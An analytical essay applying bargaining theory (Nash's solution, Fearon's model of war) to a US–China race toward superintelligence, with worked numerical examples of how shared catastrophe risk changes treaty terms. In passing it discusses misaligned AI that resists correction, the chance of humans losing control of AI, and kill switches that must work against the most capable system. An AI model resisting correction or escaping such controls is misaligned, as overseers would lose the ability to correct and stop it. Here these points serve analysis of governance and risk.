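# Shared catastrophe risk and the bargaining over the long-term future

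## How the cost of failing to agree shapes a bargain

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from agreement. Textbook examples include wage talks between an employer and a union, and trade between two countries. Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to apply it to the long-term future, where the stakes are who will control the resources of Earth and space and whose values will govern their use. The parties may be states, companies or groups of people with rival moral views. Unlike an employer and a union, they also face the risk of a shared catastrophe, a disaster that harms all parties whoever caused it.

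*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers a choice the United States and China could face. They could agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise come out ahead. Or they could race to build the most powerful AI, each hoping for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to impose its will on all the others. The winner might take nearly everything, but the race might also ruin both countries. Does the chance of joint ruin make them more likely to agree, and does it change how they would divide the resources?

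Ruin could come from the technology itself. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at virtually all economically relevant work. The danger they have in mind is misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend and may resist correction. Such a system would threaten the country that built it as much as the country that lost the race. Roussel and colleagues contrast it on this point with nuclear weapons, but the contrast is overdrawn, because a nuclear war would also ruin both sides and an AI race might help to cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and raise the chance of a Taiwan Strait crisis leading to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025)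 counts nuclear instability among the risks that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would increase. It also questions whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### The disagreement point and the Nash solution

Suppose two powers, A and B, have 100 units of future resources to divide. Each has a no-agreement payoff, dA for A and dB for B, which is what it can expect if bargaining fails. Theorists call this pair of payoffs the disagreement point. If A expects 40 from a failed negotiation, it will turn down any deal that gives it 39. The surplus, 100 − dA − dB, is what the two powers gain together by agreeing. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both prefer to no agreement.

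Kıbrıs (2008), in the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that a deal in this set-up needs everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. This is why the no-agreement payoffs matter so much even when nobody expects to end up with them.

The bargaining range usually contains many divisions, and a theory of bargaining needs some way to pick one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. No other deal should be better for both parties. Parties in mirror-image positions should gain equally. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen should not change the outcome, and neither should changing the units used to measure a party's satisfaction. Nash proved that only one rule, the Nash bargaining solution, meets all of these conditions: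 choose the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their no-agreement payoffs.

In Nash's own example, two men, Bill and Jack, can swap belongings but have no money. If they fail to agree, each keeps what he has, and Nash counts that outcome as zero gain for both. Under his rule, the best swap is the one with the largest product of the two men's gains. Jack gets a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Bill gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his, and no other swap gives a product as high as 60.

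The rule becomes much simpler when the parties can transfer payoffs, so that a unit lost by one is a unit gained by the other. Money often works this way. The two gains then add up to the surplus, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. Each party therefore gets its no-agreement payoff plus half the surplus. For A that comes to dA + (100 − dA − dB)/2, which simplifies to

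A's share = 50 + (dA − dB)/2

and B gets the rest. The formula depends only on the gap between the two no-agreement payoffs. Their level drops out.

Nash's tidy result depends on strong assumptions. His bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and neither can affect the other's well-being without its consent. An AI race badly violates that last condition, because one side's recklessness can kill the other. Each power's prospects without a deal depend partly on what its rival chooses to do to it, and a power may even gain by deliberately making the no-agreement outcome worse.

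### How a common danger changes the split

Start with a race that carries no danger. A is ahead in AI and would win 70% of the time, and the winner takes everything. If both powers care only about their average share, dA is 70 and dB is 30. The two payoffs already add up to 100, so there is no surplus. The only division that neither power would refuse is 70/30, and neither gains anything by signing it. (A power that dislikes gambling would give something up for certainty, which creates a surplus with no catastrophe in sight.)

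If the race instead has a 50% chance of destroying everything the two powers are competing for, each no-agreement payoff falls by half, to 35 for A and 15 for B. The surplus is 100 − 50 = 50, and A's share is 50 + (35 − 15)/2 = 60, so the split moves from 70/30 to 60/40. The split narrows because the risk lowers A's no-agreement payoff by 35 units and B's by only 15. If the deal goes through, B gets more than it would if racing were safe. A still does far better by signing than by racing, but would prefer that racing were safe.

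If the race instead lowers each power's payoff by the same 25 units, as a long campaign of mutual sabotage might, the no-agreement payoffs are 45 and 5. The surplus is again 50, so the two powers have as much reason to settle as when they faced even odds of total loss. But A's share is 50 + (45 − 5)/2 = 70, the same as with no danger.

This is an instance of a general property. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* derives Nash's solution mainly from the principle that the agreed division should not change if the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. The disagreement points (45, 5), (50, 10) and (60, 20) all lie on a straight line ending at (70, 30), so they all lead to a 70/30 division. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) applies the same principle to a family of rival solutions, so the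 property does not depend on Nash's rule alone.

The table adds the bargaining range, in terms of the shares A could receive, and three further dangers.

| If the powers fail to agree | dA | dB | Surplus | A's possible shares | Nash split (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race is safe | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 only | 70/30 |
| 50% chance of losing everything | 35 | 15 | 50 | 35 to 85 | 60/40 |
| Each power loses 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 to 95 | 70/30 |
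| 15% chance of losing everything | 59.5 | 25.5 | 15 | 59.5 to 74.5 | 67/33 |
| 50% chance of an outcome that both rate 20 points worse than nothing | 25 | 5 | 70 | 25 to 95 | 60/40 |
| A loses 10, B loses 20 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60 to 90 | 75/25 |

The 15% is the risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues attach to racing. They base it on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. The step from a range of expert guesses to a single figure is somewhat loose, and they acknowledge that the surveys carry significant uncertainty. If the 15% is accurate, shared danger does little to level the parties, because the leader loses only three points out of 70 to a risk that most people would find appalling.

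Roussel and colleagues also allow the loss from catastrophe to exceed the whole value of winning, since human extinction may be a far greater loss than any strategic gain. The row with the outcome worse than nothing uses this assumption. The chance of losing the prize moves the split closer to equal, at 60/40. The harm beyond that loss raises the surplus from 50 to 70 but doesn't change the split, because it affects both powers equally. The split would change again if that harm were greater for one power than for the other.

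A shared danger can even favour the leader. In the last row, A loses 10 and B loses 20, perhaps because A has better shelters or fewer cities within range, and A's share rises to 75.

So a common danger widens the bargaining range if agreeing reduces that danger, and whether it also changes the division depends on how the loss falls on each side. If the two powers faced a 50% chance of total loss whether or not they signed, a deal over the 100 units would be worth 50 on average. They can expect the same from racing, so there would be no surplus. An agreement that cut the chance of loss from 50% to 20% would be worth 80 on average, leaving a surplus of 30. If both sides expect a treaty to do little for safety, they have little reason to sign it, however frightened they are.

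### From a possible deal to an actual one

The arithmetic so far shows only whether a deal exists that would be better for all parties. It doesn't show whether they will reach the deal and keep it, or who will get the larger share. People can easily confuse these questions, for example by showing that everyone would be better off without a race and then assuming that the race will stop.

Whether a deal exists at all depends on what the governments believe. Roussel and colleagues observe that states act on the danger they perceive, so a catastrophe that neither government expects adds nothing to the surplus either of them sees.

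Two AI firms can fail to reach a good deal even when one is available. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows this in a model where the firms choose their speed from moment to moment. They can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means developing only as fast as safety work can keep up. Once the leading firm's system gets ahead of safety work, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior from which neither firm gains by departing alone. When the risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium, and in between, both are. In that middle range, two firms that are equally advanced and at the limit of what safety work can support would each do at least as well by pacing together. They can still end up racing, because neither gains by holding back while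 the other races.

Deals between great powers are even harder to keep because, as Forethought notes, there is no stronger body to enforce the terms. Fear of sanctions or a bad reputation normally gives states some reason to honour treaties, but a state that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word has little to fear from either. Forethought's essay is still more hopeful than not. It suggests that AI systems might one day enforce terms that no institution can enforce now, but concedes that one side could find it hard to verify what the other side's system is doing. Private information about each side's strength, and promises that a party will later have reason to break, can prevent a bargain even when both sides would gain from it.

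Some laboratory evidence suggests that a larger surplus makes agreement more likely. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, subjects performed either an easy or a hard task and then bargained over a surplus. Bargains failed more than three times as often after the easy task, and the paper links the failures to overconfidence. Failures were remarkably common when the surplus was low. When it was high, every pair in the easy-task condition reached agreement, and most split the surplus equally. Bargaining over small sums in a laboratory is weak evidence about whether great powers would sign a treaty, and weaker evidence about whether they would comply with it. But the effect makes sense, since a larger surplus leaves more room for a deal even when both sides overrate their claims.

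A wide range also gives the parties more to bargain over. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version of Nash's rule for parties with unequal bargaining power, in which each party's weight sets its fraction of the surplus. If the surplus is zero, bargaining power doesn't affect the division. When the danger lowers the no-agreement payoffs to 35 and 15, the surplus is 50 units, or half of the future. A weight of 80% would then give A 75 units, while the same weight for B would leave A with 45.

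The best-known bargaining solutions all give a party more when its no-agreement payoff rises and everything else stays the same (Thomson 1987, *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*). In the formula for the pie of 100, each extra point of dA adds half a point to A's share, and so does each point that B loses from dB. With three or more parties, Nash's solution can also give a bystander more when one party's no-agreement payoff rises, as Bossert (1994) explains in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*. A third power could therefore gain from a change in the rivalry between two others.

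In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) found that subjects responded only about half as much as theory predicts to changes in their own and their opponent's no-agreement payoffs. The experimenters assigned unequal payoffs at random and told both sides what the payoffs were and how much there was to divide. The results suggest that an extra point in a party's no-agreement payoff raises its share by closer to a quarter of a point than a half. If governments behave similarly, a shared danger would shift the division less than the worked examples suggest, in either direction.

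Attitudes to risk also affect the bargain. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the candidate's tariff on EU goods, on a scale from 0 to 1. The candidate wants a high tariff and the EU a low one, and if they fail to agree, the candidate does not join. When both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash solution is a tariff of one half. When the candidate becomes risk-averse, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the solution drops to one third. The EU gains because the candidate is more anxious to avoid getting nothing. Kıbrıs adds that under Nash's rule, each party does best by presenting itself as less risk-averse than it is. When the risk is a shared catastrophe, this gives an advantage to the side that can seem less afraid of it.

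## Two powers dividing the resources of space

Two powers that dislike risk have a reason to share future resources even if racing for them is perfectly safe. Forethought uses this idea to model a deal between the United States and China. Each country starts with 10 units of resources. If they race, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both governments agree on the probability p that the United States wins. Instead of racing, they can sign a treaty that divides the 10,000 units in fixed shares.

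### What a shot at everything is worth

Forethought assumes that both countries have logarithmic utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is for a country, and logarithmic utility rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in resources. One unit of resources has a utility of 0, 10 units have a utility of 1, and all 10,000 units have a utility of 4. Half of the total, or 5,000 units, has a utility of 3.7, so a country that settles for half gives up only 0.3.

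A race at even odds gives each country a 50% chance of a utility of 4 and a 50% chance of 0, for an average of 2. A guaranteed 100 units would also have a utility of 2, so economists call that amount the gamble's certainty equivalent. Each country should therefore prefer any deal that gives it more than 100 units, and an even split gives it fifty times that.

At other odds, racing has an average utility of 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China, so the certainty equivalents are 10^(4p) and 10^(4(1 − p)). These are the no-agreement payoffs, measured in resources. Subtracting them from the total gives the surplus:

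surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds the surplus is 9,800 units, or 98% of all resources. It falls to 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, to 3,688 at 95% and to 879 at 99%. Some deal is always better for both sides than racing, but the deal becomes very lopsided as one side's odds improve. At 99%, the leader would want at least 91% of the resources, and the other side would settle for about 0.01%.

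An even split suits both countries as long as p is between about 0.08 and 0.92, so even a country with a nine-in-ten chance of winning everything would rather have half for certain. This result depends on how badly the loser does as well as on the logarithmic scale. If the winner took 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, each side's certainty equivalent at even odds would be 3,000 and the surplus would be 4,000 instead of 9,800.

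Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, used the same scale to make a similar argument. If total resources grow a thousandfold, the difference between taking 50% and taking 90% matters much less to each side than getting a substantial share at all. Trying to take 90% also risks a conflict that could destroy far more than the attempt would gain. Drexler points out a weakness in logarithmic utility, which values doubling an income of $100,000 the same as doubling one of $100 million. Most people would care far more about the first. If governments are like most people, logarithmic utility understates how content they would be with half.

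### The cost of waiting

Forethought argues that both sides should want to sign early, whatever the odds. p will change as the two countries' projects succeed or fail, but neither side can predict the direction, because today's estimate already includes any change they could foresee (in mathematical terms, p is a martingale). The surplus falls more when p moves away from even odds than it rises when p moves the same distance toward them, so on average it shrinks over time.

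Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning today and, with equal probability, a 70% or 90% chance next year. Today's surplus is about 8,409 units. Next year's will be 9,353 or 6,016, respectively, which averages 7,685.

The drop of 724 units overstates what the two countries lose by waiting, though, because they will still have 10,000 units to divide if they sign next year. The surplus is smaller because the no-agreement payoffs are higher on average, and nearly all of that increase goes to the leader, the United States. If the countries always split the surplus equally, the United States gets 5,789 units by signing now. By waiting, it gets either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it values at 6,091. China gets 4,211 by signing now and values waiting at only 3,759. So the leader has reason to hold out, while the trailing side wants to settle quickly.

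Forethought reaches the same conclusion about who wants to wait, but argues that the trailing side can offer the leader better terms for signing now. In this example, a split of 6,100 to 3,900 is better for both countries than waiting. However, the combined value they place on waiting is 9,849, so signing early saves them only about 150 units out of 10,000. The argument is correct, but it gives two powers in a safe race only a weak reason to sign early.

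The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects the trailing side to want a deal more. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the group thinks China would plausibly accept, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. It is harder to explain why the leader would accept, and the risk of a shared catastrophe makes the most difference to the leader's decision.

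### Adding a catastrophe to the race

Forethought's model contains no catastrophe, so one side always wins. The following extension is not in the paper. Let c be the chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves each side with 1 unit, the same as losing. The race otherwise runs as before, and a treaty removes the danger completely. The average utility of racing falls to 4p(1 − c) for the United States and 4(1 − p)(1 − c) for China, and the certainty equivalents fall with it.

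The table compares a safe race with one that has a 20% chance of catastrophe. All amounts are in units of resources.

| Leader's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs | Surplus, safe race | Surplus, 20% danger | Least the leader would accept, safe race | Least the leader would accept, 20% danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 9,920 | 100 | 40 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 9,239 | 3,981 | 759 |
| 95% | 3,688 | 8,902 | 6,310 | 1,096 |
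| 99% | 879 | 8,527 | 9,120 | 1,472 |

When the two countries are equally likely to win, the danger of catastrophe adds almost nothing to the surplus. Each country already has a 50% chance of ending up with 1 unit, and a 20% chance of catastrophe raises that to 60%. A country with a 99% chance of winning has hardly anything to fear from a safe race, but the same danger raises its chance of ending up with 1 unit from 1% to about 21%, and the surplus grows almost tenfold.

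A danger well below 20% is enough to make the leader prefer an even split. With a 99% chance of winning, the leader prefers a guaranteed half once c is above about 6.6%. Even a country that was sure to win a safe race would take half once c passed about 7.5%, which is half the risk that Roussel and colleagues attach to racing.

A leader that prefers an even split to a race does not necessarily have to offer one. Under the Nash solution, a leader with 99% odds of winning gets about 98.5% of the resources if a race would be safe, and about 81% if c is 20%. The trailing side then gets roughly twelve times as much as it would without the danger, but still less than a fifth of the total.

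The logarithmic scale may be wrong for parties that want resources without limit. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) gives a reason people might. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and the number of years someone could live might grow almost in proportion. People soon stop caring about extra rooms in a mansion, but they may keep wanting extra years of life. A government that wants to spread its ideology across as many worlds as possible might also want resources without limit.

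If utility is linear, so that twice the resources are twice as good, the certainty equivalent of a race is the average amount a party would get. A safe race then leaves no surplus at any odds, as in the 70/30 race between A and B. (Strictly, the two averages add up to 10,001 units, because the loser keeps 1.) A 20% chance of catastrophe creates a surplus of about 2,000 units at any odds. If the leader has a 99% chance of winning, dividing this surplus equally would give it about 8,920 units and the trailing side 1,080, compared with about 100 for the trailing side in a safe race. The leader would refuse an even split of all the resources unless the chance of catastrophe reached about 49.5%.

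Shared danger therefore matters most when one side is far ahead or when the parties want resources without limit. It adds little for two evenly matched powers with logarithmic utility, because they already have almost the strongest possible reason to settle.

One power could plausibly have much better odds than the other. In a podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States could use this lead to lock rivals out of space. A 99% share of launches wouldn't mean a 99% chance of dominating the future, because rivals could fight back. But a lead that large could leave the United States with little reason to share if it thought racing was safe.

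Danger also makes delay worse. In the example where the odds move from 80% to either 70% or 90%, if the countries keep racing while they wait, with a 2% chance of catastrophe during the year, the value of waiting drops to about 5,116 units for the United States and 3,188 for China. Signing now would gain them around 1,700 units over waiting, more than ten times as much as when waiting was safe. The strongest reason to settle early is that the parties might not survive the delay, and Forethought's timing argument leaves this out.

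### How much depends on the assumptions

The danger has only a small effect at even odds largely because the extension treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing. If the loser of a safe race keeps 1,000 units, as in the earlier version, and a catastrophe still leaves each side with 1, a 20% risk of catastrophe raises the surplus at even odds from 4,000 to about 8,790. The danger therefore gives evenly matched powers a strong new reason to agree when losing would be tolerable and catastrophe would not.

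A catastrophe might also be much worse than losing to a rival. If it left each side with a hundredth of a unit, the surplus at 99% odds would rise from 8,527 to about 9,413. If it left nothing, logarithmic utility would be minus infinity. A country that followed this formula would give up all but a grain of sand to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. No government behaves like that, so the formula is a poor guide to how governments would weigh total ruin.

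Another assumption is that the treaty removes the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doesn't expect his own proposal, Plan A, to do so. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A goes ahead. He thinks humans would more likely than not lose control of AI under current race conditions.

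Suppose the danger is 50% in a race and 15% under a treaty. A leader with 99% odds would accept a treaty share of about 214 units, and the surplus would be around 9,785. If the danger in a race is only 20% and the treaty still leaves 15%, the leader wants about 5,334 units and the surplus falls to 4,665. If the treaty makes no difference to safety, the surplus returns to 879.

The two sides must also agree on p and c. With logarithmic utility, a deal can survive considerable disagreement about p. Even if racing is safe and both countries believe they are likely to win, a deal still offers some surplus until each puts its own chance above about 92.5%. With linear utility and no danger, any such overconfidence rules out a deal. Disagreement about c is a greater obstacle when the odds are uneven, because a leader that thinks racing is safe will hold out for 91% of the resources, however dangerous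 its rival thinks racing is.

### Holding the leader to the treaty

The leader's temptation to break the treaty once it can win outright is an example of a commitment problem. Fear of catastrophe gives the leader a reason to keep its word only as long as breaking the treaty would restart a dangerous race. That reason would disappear if the leader could safely seize everything.

Forethought proposes stopping either side from reaching that point. The two countries could keep roughly the balance of power they started with as they grow, and respond to small violations with limited retaliation. This works only if each side can see how strong the other is, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation to forgo a quick gain. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly relied on satellites and on-site inspections to let each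 side monitor the other's weapons.

The two economies would have to grow at nearly the same rate. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would be about nine times its starting value after ten years. Under Plan A, countries therefore cap their growth at one doubling a year by limiting and trading computing power. A leading country that could grow faster would have to give up that extra growth every year, so it would still be tempted to leave the agreement after signing.

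Forethought also worries that the technology for a breakaway could be easy to build in secret and hard to monitor. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. By Alexander's account, it estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the other 1.5%. Nobody has tried anything like this on such a scale, and the estimate of a decade depends on how quickly AI software improves. Even so, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the group's own analysis puts the chance that the treaty collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%.

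Plan A proposes ways to limit the damage if the treaty collapses. One would give each country kill switches for data centres that its rival built after the treaty. Another would place new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone. If the treaty failed, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had when they signed.

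*Tom Davidson's Shortform* suggests a similar arrangement between the United States and smaller allies that supply it with chips in exchange for access to its best AI. The allies might fear that the United States would abandon them once it had superintelligence, and a kill switch would let them respond if it did. The arrangement's weak point is that the switch has to keep working against the most capable AI system in the world. Forethought also considers AI systems that would retaliate automatically against violations.

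### Agreeing in stages

A shorter-term treaty is easier to sign. Forethought suggests that the countries could begin by dividing the resources they expect to use within, say, 20 years, and commit to negotiating the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be.

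Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a case where staged terms worked. Intelsat, an international organisation, built and ran a global satellite communications network. Under interim agreements signed in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. It promised to renegotiate later, even though it expected to lose influence. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and ended an American company's management of the system. According to *How to make the future better*, making the first agreements temporary helped persuade other countries to join.

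The comparison is encouraging but limited. The United States wanted allies for a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to build ground stations or let American companies build them. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would not need such cooperation, and it would have far more to gain by refusing to renegotiate than the United States did in 1969.

Forethought accepts that staging loses some of the benefit of an early deal. If one country has pulled ahead by the time of the review, the new terms will reflect its strength. In the safe-race model, a country whose odds had risen from 50% to 99% could demand 91% of whatever was left to divide. Both sides would expect this and might race to be stronger at the review, which could undo the original treaty. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* reports that the AI Futures Project has considered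 handing out 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The group warns that people who expect a division based on bargaining power will spend the period of fastest AI progress competing for a stronger position.

### Enforcing the treaty together

The two countries could instead build an enforcer stronger than either of them. Forethought imagines an impartial military, controlled by jointly designed AI systems, that would uphold the treaty and otherwise keep order. In the past, whoever captured such a force would have gained its power, but Forethought hopes that AI controllers could be tamper-proof and that both sides could verify their aims. The countries could also merge some of their institutions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and currency, so that each came to depend on the other.

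Enforcement would become harder as the parties spread out. If an aggressor seized an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that the enforcer has to be present everywhere in advance. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" with a decisive advantage over the colony the probe founded. It would stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, launching probes without a nightwatchman, or building anything that could destroy the universe. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies.

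The essay acknowledges that a flaw common to all the nightwatchmen would put every settlement at risk, while varied designs would increase the chance that at least one was faulty. The system would also need extensive surveillance, and a badly chosen set of rules could last for ever. The essay's authors would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

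Some readers of Forethought's original paper doubt that the two powers should divide space at all. In the comments on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), OscarD argues that two separate camps could threaten each other, fight, or waste resources in a scramble to expand. OscarD would rather have the countries build one superintelligence together, give each of them some influence over its decisions, and let it reflect on moral questions. Each government presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own values, so each might expect to do well, and their disagreement about the future makes this deal more attractive. Michael Dickens replies that countries able to cooperate this closely should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely. Both proposals are meant to end the race, which dividing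 resources does not do on its own.

### Choosing before anyone is ready

An early treaty would also lock in very important choices before people understand them. Forethought distinguishes regretting bad luck, as any insurance buyer may, from discovering that a decision was foolish given what people knew at the time. In its example, the Russian government of the 1990s gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government that bargained away galaxies could make a similar mistake on behalf of everyone who will ever live under it.

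Forethought proposes clauses that would void a deal if a later, agreed-upon AI model judged that the parties had seriously misunderstood it. In the same discussion as OscarD, Owen Cotton-Barratt goes further and suggests that if the parties trust future decision-makers to cancel an unwise deal, they could agree only on general principles now and let those wiser people work out the terms. Both ideas would make a deal harder to enforce, because the more room a treaty leaves for later judgement, the easier it is for a country that has pulled ahead to argue for a way out.

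Another safeguard is to limit how much anyone can commit early, perhaps to 10% of their future claim. Forethought has this limit in mind for private individuals, but a similar one would work well for two powers in its model, as long as the race was safe. Suppose a treaty guaranteed each country 500 units and left them to race for the other 9,000. The loser would have 500 units instead of 1. If each country were equally likely to win, it would value this arrangement at about 2,179 units, compared with 100 for a race without a treaty.

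The limited treaty protects much less against a shared catastrophe, because the race still happens. If there is a 20% chance that disaster leaves each side with 1 unit, the limited treaty's value falls to about 470 units, while a treaty that ended the race and split everything equally would still be worth 5,000. Two powers that mainly fear losing to each other can leave most of the future undecided. If they mainly fear a catastrophe caused by the race, they have to stop it, but they could do that without deciding who gets which galaxy.

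## War between states that would both lose by it

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could usually do better by dividing it without fighting, in line with their chances of winning. States have nevertheless gone to war many times, often knowing how destructive it would be. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how this could happen even between rational governments that take the losses into account.

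In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, but A loses cA and B loses cB from the war itself. A can expect p − cA from fighting, so it will refuse any smaller share. B can expect 1 − p − cB, so it will let A have up to p + cB. Both states prefer any division between these limits to war. The width of this bargaining range is cA + cB, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

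Fearon describes two players who can either agree on a split of $100 or fight, paying $20 each for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

Fearon argues that a settlement that would satisfy both sides nearly always exists, though many scholars had assumed that some wars happen for lack of one. To explain a war, we therefore have to explain why the two governments couldn't find that settlement or keep it. He offers three reasons. Governments have private information and an incentive to bluff about it. They may face a commitment problem, because one of them will later have reason to break the deal. Or they may be fighting over something that can't be divided, which he finds the least convincing of the three.

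### Why governments don't just tell each other

If both players in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each expects $80 from fighting and no split will satisfy both. Rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so they could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. But each also wants a good deal, and a government that seems stronger or more willing to fight will get a better one.

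Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put his own country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia made no real concessions. Japan could not easily correct Russia's mistake. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

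In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing. Jagow, the German secretary of state, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A warning is convincing only if a bluffer would hesitate to give it. Governments therefore mobilise troops, sign alliances or stake their reputations at home. These steps can themselves bring on a war, so taking them is a form of brinkmanship, in which a state risks war to show that it is willing to fight.

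If hidden military strength often caused wars, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should sometimes have concluded that it was stronger than they had thought. Fearon acknowledges that he knows of no clear case of this. Leaders do often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight, which suggests that uncertainty about resolve matters more. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

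### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Fearon uses a simple model to show how private information can cause a war even when both sides agree on who is stronger. State A makes one demand, and state B either accepts it or fights. The numbers below follow his set-up but are not his.

Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning. War would cost A 0.1, or a tenth of the territory's value. Only B knows what war would cost B, and as far as A can tell, any figure from 0 to 0.4 is equally likely.

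Let A demand 0.5 + y. Accepting costs B an amount y compared with an even split, so B will fight if its cost of war is less than y. The chance of war is therefore y/0.4, and the chance that B accepts is (0.4 − y)/0.4. If B accepts, A gets 0.5 + y instead of the 0.4 it expects from war, a gain of y + 0.1. A's best demand maximises the chance of acceptance multiplied by this gain:

(0.4 − y)(y + 0.1)/0.4

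The two terms in brackets always add up to 0.5, so their product is largest when each is 0.25, which makes y equal to 0.15. A therefore demands 65% of the territory, and B fights if its cost is below 0.15. The probability of that is 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%.

A could have guaranteed peace by demanding only 50%, but demanding 65% is worth about 55.6% on average, allowing for the risk of war. If A knew how much B would lose by fighting, it would demand exactly as much as B would tolerate, and there would be no war.

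If all the losses from war double, A loses 0.2 and B loses anywhere from 0 to 0.8. A now maximises (0.8 − y)(y + 0.2). The two factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 0.5, which makes y 0.3. The chance of war is 0.3/0.8, which is still 37.5%. War remains just as likely despite being twice as destructive, because A responds to the greater danger by demanding twice as much above an even split.

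The result changes if both sides recognise that war carries an extra danger. Suppose this danger adds 0.1 to each side's cost of war. A's cost is now 0.2, and B's lies between 0.1 and 0.5. B accepts with probability (0.5 − y)/0.4, so A maximises (0.5 − y)(y + 0.2). The two factors add up to 0.7, so their product is largest when each is 0.35, which makes y 0.15, the same as before. But B now fights only if its cost is between 0.1 and 0.15, which has a probability of 0.05/0.4, or 12.5%.

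If each state's extra loss is 0.15, A maximises (0.55 − y)(y + 0.25). The product is largest when both factors equal 0.4, so y is again 0.15. B's loss from war is now at least 0.15, so B never fights.

| Change to the original example | A's cost | B's cost, known only to B | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 65% | 37.5% |
| All costs double | 0.2 | 0 to 0.8 | 80% | 37.5% |
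| Only B's possible costs double | 0.1 | 0 to 0.8 | 85% | 43.75% |
| A alone loses a further 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 60% | 25% |
| Both lose a further 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 65% | 12.5% |
| Both lose a further 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.55 | 65% | 0 |
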